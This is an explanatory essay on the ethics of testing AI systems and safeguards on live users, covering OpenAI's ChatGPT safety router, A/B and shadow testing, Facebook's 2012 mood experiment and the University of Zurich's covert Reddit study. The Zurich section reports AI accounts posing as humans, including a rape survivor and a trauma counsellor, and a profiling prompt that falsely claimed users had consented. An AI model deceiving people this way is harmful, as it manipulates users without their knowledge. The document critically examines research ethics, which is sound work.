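# Who bears the cost when AI safety is tested on live users

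## What a live test is and who can be harmed by one

A live test is a trial of an AI system or safeguard in a working service or on the open internet, where it can affect real people. A safeguard is a feature that should prevent harm, such as a filter, a warning or a switch to a more cautious model. Companies that run AI services and public institutes that examine them both conduct live tests. These tests can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, but they also burden people, many of whom never agreed to take part. The debate over who should bear those burdens borrows heavily from the ethics of medical research, which faced much the same problem decades earlier.

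In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router in its chatbot ChatGPT. When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the router could send the user's message to a different model that OpenAI considered better suited to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). OpenAI had first presented the idea as a measure for "acute distress", as The Decoder noted, so the test covered more conversations than users might have expected. Many subscribers objected. They could not turn the router off, and it was hard to tell when it had switched models, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

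### Ways to run a test on real traffic

The router was a live test because an unproven safeguard acted on real conversations. Who is at risk in such a test depends largely on how the company arranges it.

In an A/B test, the company randomly gives different users different versions of a service and compares the results. Software would assign each user by chance to ChatGPT with the router or without it, and analysts would then work out the average effect:

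average effect = average result with the router − average result without it

Random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects, apart from chance variation, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the router. But the comparison covers only the result the company chose to measure. Measuring how long people keep chatting, for example, doesn't show whether anyone felt worse afterwards. Some experimenters do look for harm. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of AI sales agents on working websites, treated honesty and customer welfare as results on a par with revenue. Auditors who did not know which version a customer had dealt with read thousands of conversations, plus every one that had drawn a complaint.

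In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The aim is mainly to limit damage, and the first users need not be a random sample. Small first stages miss rare harms. Suppose a new feature seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the company starts with 10,000 users. The chance that nobody in that stage is harmed is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%, so the company would most likely see nothing wrong and continue the release. By the time ten million people had the feature, the company should expect about 100 of them to have been seriously harmed.

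The least harmful kind of live test is a shadow test, in which the company runs the new system on real traffic without letting its output reach or affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow test of a monitor that looks for signs of fabrication in an AI agent's output. On the first production run, a rule meant to catch repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared and that repeated for legitimate reasons. Had the monitor been in regular use, this false alarm would have recurred every day and buried real warnings. The team fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising any alarm. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it reveals little about whether the monitor catches real faults, which the team tested with a small set of offline checks.

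A shadow test of the ChatGPT router could have measured how often it would switch models, but not how a distressed person would react to a switch, because no user would have been switched. In a shadow test, the new system still processes people's messages, so some loss of privacy is possible.

### Testing models, testing safeguards and learning from release

Discussions of AI testing often treat three activities as one, although they put different people at risk. Researchers who test whether a model is safe want to know what it can do and how it behaves, and they can often find out without testing it on a public service. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four online experiments in which people held a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. All the participants had given informed consent, though, meaning free agreement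 by someone who knows what the researchers will do, why and at what risk. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, approved the work.

Researchers can warn participants and monitor their safety even in a long test of covert influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the researchers told participants at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information. They also set up instant alerts so that they could step in if an exchange became unsafe.

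To test a safeguard, developers need to know how many dangerous cases it catches and how often it raises a false alarm by acting on a user or request that posed no danger. They can test whether it catches dangerous requests in a laboratory, using requests they write themselves. But false alarms depend on the wide variety of things ordinary people type, which gives developers a reason to test on live traffic.

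Most of the people a safeguard acts on in such a test will not be in danger, because so few users are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from people in danger, and that the safeguard catches 90% of those and wrongly acts on 1% of the rest. It would then make 90 correct catches and 999 false alarms, or about eleven false alarms for every correct catch. A safeguard can be well worth having at that rate, but most of the people affected by its mistakes are not the people it protects.

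A company can also release a product and fix what goes wrong, without writing down a question in advance, setting up a comparison group or deciding what result would stop the rollout. Users carry a risk, as they would in a test, but the company may learn less because it cannot easily tell whether the new version caused a harm or the harm would have happened anyway.

The Belmont Report (1979), the founding American statement on research ethics, draws a similar distinction in medicine. It says that a doctor who tries something new is not doing research merely because the treatment is untested. But it also says that radically new procedures should go through formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. By that standard, a company that makes a radical change should formally test it early rather than wait for complaints.

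### Who can bear a burden

A test burden is any harm or loss that a test causes someone, such as distress, lost time, worse service or lost privacy. The most obvious people to bear one are users who get the new version. With the router, they might lose their chosen model mid-conversation, or get a poor answer from an untried system at a bad moment.

Users who keep the old version can also be harmed, because if the safeguard works, they go without it for as long as the test runs. In the Tuskegee study, a terrible example from medicine, American researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become widely available, to avoid interrupting the project. The comparison group in an A/B test is in a better position than those men while nobody knows whether the new version helps. Once the company knows which version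 is worse, it has little excuse for leaving people on it.

A live test can also harm people close to users. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research, collected examples from medicine and other fields in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). If a trial treatment for delirium fails, the patient may become aggressive and hurt a caregiver. Residents of a building may consent to a test of recycled wastewater, but visitors who haven't consented use the same taps. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a user bad advice about a child or partner could harm that child or partner.

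A bystander is someone who is affected by a test but neither uses the service nor agreed to take part. SACHRP avoided the word because it suggests physical presence, and some research harms happen at a distance. In AI tests, bystanders are usually far away. For example, a person who runs a small website may have to deal with an AI agent that someone on another continent is trying out, and may never learn that it was a test.

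Some harms fall on a group more than on any one member. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments that hidden AI accounts posted on a Reddit debating forum during an unauthorised experiment. It raises the possibility that research rules built around individual consent overlook damage to a community's shared norms.

A live test also creates work for the support staff who answer complaints, the volunteer moderators who remove posts, and the researchers who read alerts. SACHRP counts research staff and other workers at research sites among the people a study can harm. Volunteers' time is particularly easy to overlook because no company pays for it.

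### The costs of testing and of not testing

The Belmont commission listed psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harm, and warned reviewers not to look only at pain and injury. Most burdens from a chatbot test are far smaller than the ones the commission had in mind, but they can add up. A test that wastes one minute for each of six million users wastes 100,000 hours in total. That total doesn't settle the moral question of whether any number of wasted minutes can be as bad as one serious injury.

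Declining to test also puts future users at risk, because they will get either an untried safeguard or none. The commission accepted this point in the Belmont Report, writing that avoiding harm "requires learning what is harmful" and that people may face some risk while researchers learn. Research can also reveal dangers in accepted routine practices. Future users are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them yet, whereas a subscriber whose conversation the router interrupts can complain immediately.

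However, this argument supports finding out without favouring any particular method. The commission told researchers to limit risks to those the study needs, and to ask whether it needs human subjects at all. If a company could have learned the same thing from a shadow test or willing volunteers, the interests of future users do not justify a live test.

### The rules the debate inherits

The Belmont Report, written by a commission the US Congress set up in 1974, rests on three principles. One of them, respect for persons, means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. It calls for informed consent, which means that people receive enough information, understand it and agree without pressure. Researchers may withhold information only if the study cannot work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan to debrief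 participants afterwards where appropriate. After Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users' moods, people argued publicly about whether accepting a website's terms of service comes anywhere near this standard.

Beneficence means doing no harm, and getting the most benefit for the least harm. Knowledge that helps society counts as a benefit, but risks to the people in the study normally carry special weight.

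Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. The commission noted that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. It warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and users of a running service are about as easy to reach as any research subjects have been.

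Applying all this to live tests stretches it somewhat. In a footnote, the commission declined to set policy on "social experimentation" and left the matter to a successor, because it thought such experiments might raise quite different problems. Scholars have extended the principles anyway. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) adopts all three for AI research and adds accountability, partly because technology companies have commercial interests in the results and far more money and legal help than the participants.

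The principles work mainly through ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) traces the model to a research hospital that the National Institutes of Health opened in 1953. In 1966 the Surgeon General extended the review policy to outside researchers who held Public Health Service grants. Oversight spread with federal funding and is still largely limited to research that receives it.

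The main US regulation today is the Common Rule. As codified in the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, it covers human research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted the policy. The rule defines research as systematic investigation that aims at generalizable knowledge. A test that a company pays for itself therefore usually falls outside the rule, and the company can often also argue that it only meant to improve a product. The US health department, HHS, cites research funded by private companies as an example of what the rule may not cover. Trials of new drugs and medical devices come under separate but very similar rules. Consumer law forbids deceptive business practices but does not require an ethics board to review a chatbot test.

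Many universities, by contrast, have signed agreements that require a review board to oversee all their research on people, whoever funds it. The board at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), for example, also oversees studies without federal money, although UMBC's *IRB Non Federally Funded Research* (2025) relaxes some federal requirements for their consent forms.

Two trials from late 2026 show how much consent and ethics review can depend on who runs the test. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the eight-week persuasion study exempt from full review, but its participants still gave informed consent. In *Selling in the Wild*, the website owners consented in writing, while their visitors had a privacy notice and a consent banner. The researchers did not claim outside ethics approval, but they had the AI agents identify themselves as AI, in line with Californian and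 EU law.

Academic practice is uneven too. McKee reviewed papers from two large AI conferences for which researchers had collected data from people. Of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, 54% reported independent review and 44% reported consent. At AAAI from 2021 to 2023, the figures were 10% and 3%. Some researchers may have had approval without reporting it.

None of these rules does much to protect bystanders. Researchers must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but otherwise the federal rules barely mention people outside the study, apart from fetuses and newborns. SACHRP advised ethics boards to consider outsiders when the risk to them is more than minimal, especially if they do not know about it and cannot protect themselves. A company that adopted the Common Rule in full would have almost no guidance on bystanders like the stranger with the website.

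### What the principles leave open

A company can pick the first users for a test at random, ask for volunteers, or launch in a few countries before the rest, and each choice puts the risk on different people. The Belmont Report's principle of justice rules out some of these choices in some circumstances, but it doesn't establish which one is fairest.

How should those who run a live test compensate the people it affects? For riskier studies, US rules require researchers to tell participants what treatment is available if they are hurt, but this doesn't oblige researchers to pay for the injury. The US government eventually provided reparations over the Tuskegee syphilis study, including to infected partners and children who were never in the study. That was a response to one notorious case, and a user who loses an afternoon to a faulty safeguard has no comparable claim.

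Live tests raise the question of when realism justifies risk. Testing on volunteers who know what is coming is safer, but knowing may change how they behave. For example, someone in distress may close the window if the chatbot changes models unexpectedly, but carry on if they expected the change.

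## Facebook's 2012 mood experiment and the argument over consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. The news feed is the page where users see their friends' posts. Facebook did not ask these users beforehand or tell them afterwards. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University in PNAS, a leading scientific journal. Many people were furious. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails and that both Facebook and Kramer apologised. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), by the journal's editor-in-chief, soon questioned how Facebook had collected the data.

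Companies that test AI safeguards on chatbot users often rely on the same kind of consent that Facebook did, though its experiment did not involve such a safeguard. People still argue about that consent largely in the terms they used in 2014.

Facebook had a reason to investigate how it affected users' moods because its executives had come across research in 2011 suggesting that the site made people unhappy, as Kuhs (2016) recounts in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing*. Some researchers thought friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives, while others thought gloomy posts brought them down.

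### How the experiment worked

Friends post more than anyone can read, so Facebook's software already chose which posts to show. For the study, it classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. No researcher read the posts. Facebook then ran two experiments side by side, holding back positive posts in one and negative posts in the other. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software dropped each post of that kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's account number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

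Each experiment needed its own comparison group, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Dropping a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of a feed, while dropping a tenth of the negative ones removes 2.24%. Users in the comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week, and Kramer and colleagues compared the words they used.

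| Posts Facebook held back | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words | Words written, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points | 99.7% |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect on emotional wording was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Kramer and colleagues argued that even their smallest effect mattered because, at Facebook's size in early 2013, it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The drop in how much people wrote was easier to see, at 3.3% for those who saw fewer positive posts. That finding is useful to Facebook because it sells advertising.

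The experiment may have done its subjects almost no harm, but its results can't establish that because they are averages. Positive words made up about 5% of what participants wrote. If one person in fifty had stopped using positive words and everyone else had carried on as before, the average would also have fallen by 0.1 percentage points. Word counts are an indirect measure of mood, since some people may have only matched the tone of what they saw. Nobody asked the participants how they felt, and Facebook acknowledged that some of them may have been minors.

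### Who reviewed it

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics' two main complaints were that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

Accounts of the study's ethics review conflict. PNAS required approval from an ethics board. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, said the researchers had told her that Cornell's board approved the study, treating the data as a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell said its board had decided that no review was necessary, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results. The law professor James Grimmelmann set these statements side by side in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), on his blog, The Laboratorium. Cornell described its researchers' part before the experiment as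 "initial discussions", but the published paper credited all three authors with designing the research.

Fiske later wrote in an email, quoted by Retraction Watch, that the data presumably already existed when the researchers applied to the board. If so, the board's decision could not have protected anyone in the experiment. Facebook had no equivalent board at the time. A former member of its data science team said that colleagues could run almost any test as long as it didn't annoy users.

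Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, called this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", after the American name for an ethics board. Research rules stop applying when a university that must follow them hands enough of the work to a company that doesn't have to. In a letter from the Francis King Carey School of Law (2014) to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry pointed out that, by Cornell's reasoning, university researchers could design the Stanford prison experiment, have a company carry it out at its headquarters, and avoid review.

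In a milder note in July 2014, Verma wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules. He defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected those principles. In October 2014, Facebook announced a new research review policy, which is included in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014).

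### Whether accepting the terms was consent

Facebook's users lacked the information, understanding and free choice that informed consent requires. Kramer and colleagues nevertheless wrote that users had given informed consent, because the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account.

Facebook's January 2012 policy did not contain the word "research", which the company added four months later. In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks critics made too much of this, since virtually nobody reads such policies. She adds that the policy did mention using people's information to keep Facebook "safe and secure", which she thinks covers a test of whether the feed was harming users. These points fairly answer the complaint about one missing word, but the first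 also weakens the claim that users consented, because people can't understand terms they haven't read.

Grimmelmann and Henry had a better objection. The policy covered what Facebook could do with information it observed about its users, such as their posts, but it did not mention changing what they saw, for example by hiding friends' posts, in order to study them.

Users' agreement was also not especially free, because they could not stay on Facebook and decline the experiments. According to AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, this was one of Grimmelmann's main reasons for rejecting the consent claim. Leaving Facebook was hard too. Levine argues in *what the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics* that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, so nobody can casually give up one with a billion members. A chatbot subscriber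 can move to a competitor more easily, although the competitor probably runs experiments too.

So the terms of service were not informed consent. That doesn't settle whether the experiment was wrong, because an ethics board can waive consent for a minimal-risk study that would not work otherwise. Telling people that Facebook was about to hide their friends' happy posts would have ruined this one. Meyer argued in 2014 that a board could legitimately have approved it. But in a commentary in *Nature* that year, she and five other ethicists said that the researchers should have sought a review voluntarily and told participants afterwards what had happened. These measures normally make up for the absence of consent, and Facebook took neither.

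### The case for testing without asking

*Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) makes an argument that applies well beyond the Facebook study. Companies constantly introduce new products and practices without knowing how they will affect people. Hardly anyone objects to this, yet many people object when a company gives a new version to half its users and compares the results. Meyer calls this inconsistency the "A/B illusion".

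Meyer's example, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, is an employer who suspects that some staff save too little for retirement. The employer could add a line to the annual letter telling workers what colleagues of their age save, which might encourage them or might do nothing. The employer is free to send everyone the old letter or everyone the new one, on a hunch and without asking. If a coin toss decides each person's letter instead, all workers still get a letter the employer could have sent them anyway, and only this option shows which letter works. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom experiments, makes a similar point about teachers who try a new method on a whole class. Their students run the same risk of getting something worse as they would in an experiment, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the method helped.

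The point about risk can be put in symbols. Suppose version A harms a fraction *a* of its users and version B a fraction *b*. If a company assigns people to the two versions with equal probability, then

average risk per user = (a + b) / 2

The average risk to users in a test of two versions can't exceed the risk of the worse version, which the company might otherwise have given to everybody. Suppose a service has two million users, and each month version A seriously distresses 10 users per million and version B distresses 30. Over a year, A would harm 240 people and B would harm 720, so a company that picked one by guesswork would harm 480 on average. If it instead split its users evenly for a month and then gave everyone the better version, it would harm 40 people in the first month and 220 in the remaining eleven, a total of 260.

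By the same reasoning, if OpenAI may send every emotional conversation to a different model, it may send a random half of them to find out whether this helps. Meyer also says that testing is sometimes a duty. Facebook had conflicting evidence about whether its feed was making people miserable, and she thinks it would have been exploiting its users if it had chosen not to find out. She also cites Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report. In 2010 he argued that the line between research and ordinary practice, which the report helped establish, had left research subjects overprotected and patients underprotected.

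Asking users to consent to every experiment would also be impractical, because nobody would read all the forms. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year. According to figures that Meyer collected, a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing took part in about fifteen experiments on any given day.

Meyer's argument covers only low-risk tests that measure how a practice affects the people subject to it, and that would give invalid results if those people knew about the test. She excludes experiments on unrelated scientific questions and tests that skip consent because asking is inconvenient. She favours review beforehand and debriefing afterwards. If a company gets an important result and decides not to act on it, she thinks it may have to tell its users so that they can decide whether to stay.

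### Objections to the argument

The argument assumes that the company could properly have given either version to everyone. In one experiment, the dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were compatible when its own calculations indicated otherwise. A dating site should not give all its customers false scores, so it can't defend giving them to a few by saying that it might have given them to everyone. If giving everyone B would be improper, the test should be compared with giving everyone A, and an evenly split test raises the average user's risk by (b − a)/2. In the example above, that means 20 more people harmed during the month of the test.

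Meyer accepts part of this. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, she writes, people should demand that it stop, whether or not it had measured the effect. The mood experiment is a harder case than either of these. The company filtered the feed all the time and promised nobody a particular mix of posts. But if it had announced that it would hide as many as nine in ten cheerful posts from everyone, I doubt many users would have been indifferent.

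A company can also design a test to produce the bad outcome. In most A/B tests, the company hopes to keep the new version. A feed with fewer cheerful posts makes little sense as a product, but it can help researchers find out whether gloom spreads between users. Half of Facebook's test held back gloomy posts instead, and Meyer argues that the whole experiment served users because it could show which kind of post was hurting them. Grimmelmann and Henry considered it pure research, with no benefit to the people in it.

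Even a test of a real product may help only the company. Meyer describes how Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars Entertainment, tested whether gamblers would notice if slot machines paid out less. The company put two groups of otherwise identical machines on a casino floor, one keeping 5% of the money players put in and the other 7%. Players used both equally often, so the 7% machines took 40% more from them. Caesars then switched all its machines to 7%, which led to more than $300 million in profit at the expense of later players.

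Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, suspect many of the manipulative designs now common on websites survived because they did well in A/B tests. They want companies to check every experiment for risks to people's autonomy, fair treatment and welfare, though they don't think every experiment raises an ethical problem. Companies already set limits to protect their revenue during a test, and Polonioli and colleagues propose adding ethical limits. A company testing a chatbot safeguard, for example, might stop the test if users in one group reported more distress, however good the other results looked.

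Secrecy is another problem, because people can't leave an experiment, complain about it or seek help if they don't know it exists. Grimmelmann and Henry argued that Facebook's silence could count as a deceptive practice, since a reasonable person might want to know about the experiments before deciding whether to use the site. Meyer answers that nobody can give informed consent to the unknown effects of an untested version either. That is true, but a change made for everyone is easier to notice and argue about. In a secret test, each user sees only one version and may blame a bad week on something else. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) argue in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* that this unequal relationship between researchers and users mattered more to the controversy than any effect the experiment had on people's moods.

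Meyer's argument succeeds against the claim that random assignment is wrong in itself. It is a much weaker defense of a company that tests something it could not justify giving to everyone, or that measures only its own gains.

### What surveys of the public have found

One early survey found that 57% of respondents who knew about the Facebook study would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part. Many of them had presumably heard about it from critical news coverage, and the question didn't separate dislike of experiments from dislike of hiding people's posts.

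In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and six colleagues tested whether people object to an experiment even when neither policy it compares is objectionable. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to driverless car design. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by giving doctors a list of safety precautions, either on their ID badges or on a poster. Some participants judged the badges, some the poster, and some an experiment comparing them. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy. Better-educated participants and relevant professionals reacted similarly. Some people seemed to think that an experiment needed consent but a policy for everyone did not, or that experts should already know what works, but no single explanation accounted for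 the whole effect.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). In six studies, participants judged either changes in company policy or experiments that tested them. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they objected less to an experiment that included it than to the policy itself. On this account, the public was angry with Facebook for hiding people's posts, and would have been angrier if it had hidden them from every user.

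Part of the disagreement is statistical. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone gives the experiment the same rating as the policy they like less, it averages 3 and looks less popular than either policy, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. Mislavsky and colleagues raised this objection to the 2019 results, which mostly came from asking different people about the policies and the experiment.

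Patrick Heck, Meyer and two colleagues checked this by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. In five further studies with 1,955 participants, they found that people often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies in it. So the statistical effect can explain some of the apparent aversion, but probably not all. The two teams also used different standards: Meyer's asked whether people like an experiment less than policies they accept, and Mislavsky's asked whether they like it less than its worst part. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second when one of the policies is unpopular.

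The sociologist Vincent Straub instead studied which features of a social media experiment people care about. *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40% of users valued transparency most, more than chose the purpose of the research or the effect of the intervention. Many were troubled by researchers who send private messages or deploy bots, as University of Zurich researchers later did on Reddit. These answers are consistent with either side of the dispute over experiment aversion, since a person may not object to random assignment and still want to be told about it.

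This research suggests that companies have more to fear from concealment and unpopular changes than from the word "experiment". It can't establish what a company owes its users, because most of it measures reactions to short descriptions of imaginary cases, and people can be wrong about what is good for them.

### Between full consent and none

A company could ask for general consent once, when people sign up. Researchers who store blood and tissue samples already do this, telling donors what kinds of study might use the samples without describing each one. Meyer suggests that companies put their research terms in a separate document and give users a short quiz to check that they understand it. Users might learn, for example, that they will sometimes see different versions of a page and that the company will compare how long they stay. A chatbot company could get consent for tests of its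 safeguards in the same way, at a time when the user is calm.

General consent works best if people can refuse and keep the service. The genetic testing company 23andMe requires customers to accept ordinary quality control, but asks separately before using their individual data in research meant to contribute to wider scientific knowledge. But volunteers may differ from everyone else. People who agree to tests of a distress safeguard might be less distressed, or more trusting, than those who refuse. Meyer suggests starting with volunteers and widening the test if the results are promising. This reduces the risk to others but doesn't remove the bias from the early results.

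An opt-out keeps more people in the test, mainly because most never use it. In 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees would read some users' notes to check its machine learning, unless those users opted out. After an outcry, the company quickly changed the plan so that employees would read only the notes of users who had opted in. An opt-out is easier to defend for a small change to a page than for something as private as notes or chatbot conversations.

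Telling people about a test afterwards keeps it realistic and lets them complain, ask for help or leave, although it can't undo a bad experience. OkCupid notified the users it had misled. Many managers resist debriefing people because they expect anger. Meyer reports that some experiments on retirement savings never took place because the ethics board insisted on debriefing staff and the employer refused. For sensitive subjects, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends that researchers build their own website for the study, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards. Some participants could also agree in advance to be deceived.

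Independent review can support any of these. Grimmelmann and Henry wanted the Federal Trade Commission to require Facebook to get users' informed consent, with exceptions only where the federal research rules would allow them. They also wanted it to require a review group that included users and that managers could not overrule. Polonioli and colleagues report that Raquel Benbunan-Fich has proposed a consent tool like the one for website cookies and an independent board to hear users' complaints. People tend to click cookie banners away as quickly as they accept terms of service, so the banners are not an encouraging model. Meyer warns that boards make mistakes in both directions and rarely check what researchers do after approval, but she thinks members from outside the company are worth having.

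Research ethics standards are voluntary for most companies, and some critics have given up on voluntary adoption. Klugman argues in *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* that social media companies have had decades to adopt research ethics and have chosen not to, which leaves users to quit or governments to regulate. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about the Facebook study in July 2014. He and Senator Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act, in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2023, but Congress passed none of the three versions.

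The 2019 bill applied to online services with more than 100 million monthly users. It would have stopped them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent, and agreeing to a general service agreement would not have counted as consent. It would also have required companies to have an independent review board and to tell users regularly about experiments designed to increase engagement or sales.

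Under those rules, Facebook could not have relied on its Data Use Policy to run the mood experiment. But the bill defined behavioural research so broadly that it might also have covered many harmless tests. Dickinson (2024) makes a similar argument about online fraud laws in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, saying that sweeping limits on general-purpose tools burden honest companies while enforcement of existing consumer law is underfunded. If consent were required only for experiments, a company that didn't want to ask for it could also skip the comparison and give an untested safeguard to everyone at once, exposing more people and learning less.

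## The University of Zurich's hidden AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, as if people had written them. They wanted to know how well AI can change people's minds when nobody knows it is there. Each forum on Reddit, a discussion website, has volunteer moderators who set and enforce its rules. This one has almost four million members and bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers did not ask the moderators or users for permission.

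The Zurich researchers broke the rules of a forum they did not run, so they could not claim, as Facebook could, to be adjusting their own service. They argued instead that covert AI persuasion was dangerous enough to justify breaking the rules, and that nobody could measure it using people who knew about the experiment.

### How the accounts worked

Users of r/changemyview post an opinion they accept may be flawed, and others argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

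*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes how the researchers produced their comments. Their software skipped posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third condition, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas. The software then drafted 16 replies to each post, a model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner ten minutes to three hours later.

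The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment for harm. Even so, according to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement of the experiment, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported.

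The researchers started with 34 accounts. According to Ho in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so the researchers could still see the forum from those accounts but other users could not see their posts. The researchers kept posting from the other 13, at about 10 to 15 comments a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the final total at 1,783 comments.

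### The ethics review and the aftermath

Unlike Cornell's ethics board, which had decided that it did not need to review Facebook's experiment, Zurich's committee reviewed this one in April 2024. It was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee had no power to enforce this advice. The researchers broke the forum's rules, told participants nothing during the experiment, and wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

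The moderators also said that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling of users, which was one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment.

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. The researchers refused, and the two sides argued for more than a month, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal.

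On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then dropped their plans to publish. The university said the decision was their own, though the legal threat and public anger very likely influenced it. By late May the researchers had also apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

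The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews, and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. Reddit banned the accounts, stepped up its efforts to verify that users are human, and improved its automated detection, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. None of these measures compensated the users and moderators affected by the experiment, though they may protect people from future ones.

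### What the draft reported

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human users. The personalised comments were more persuasive than those of 99% of users.

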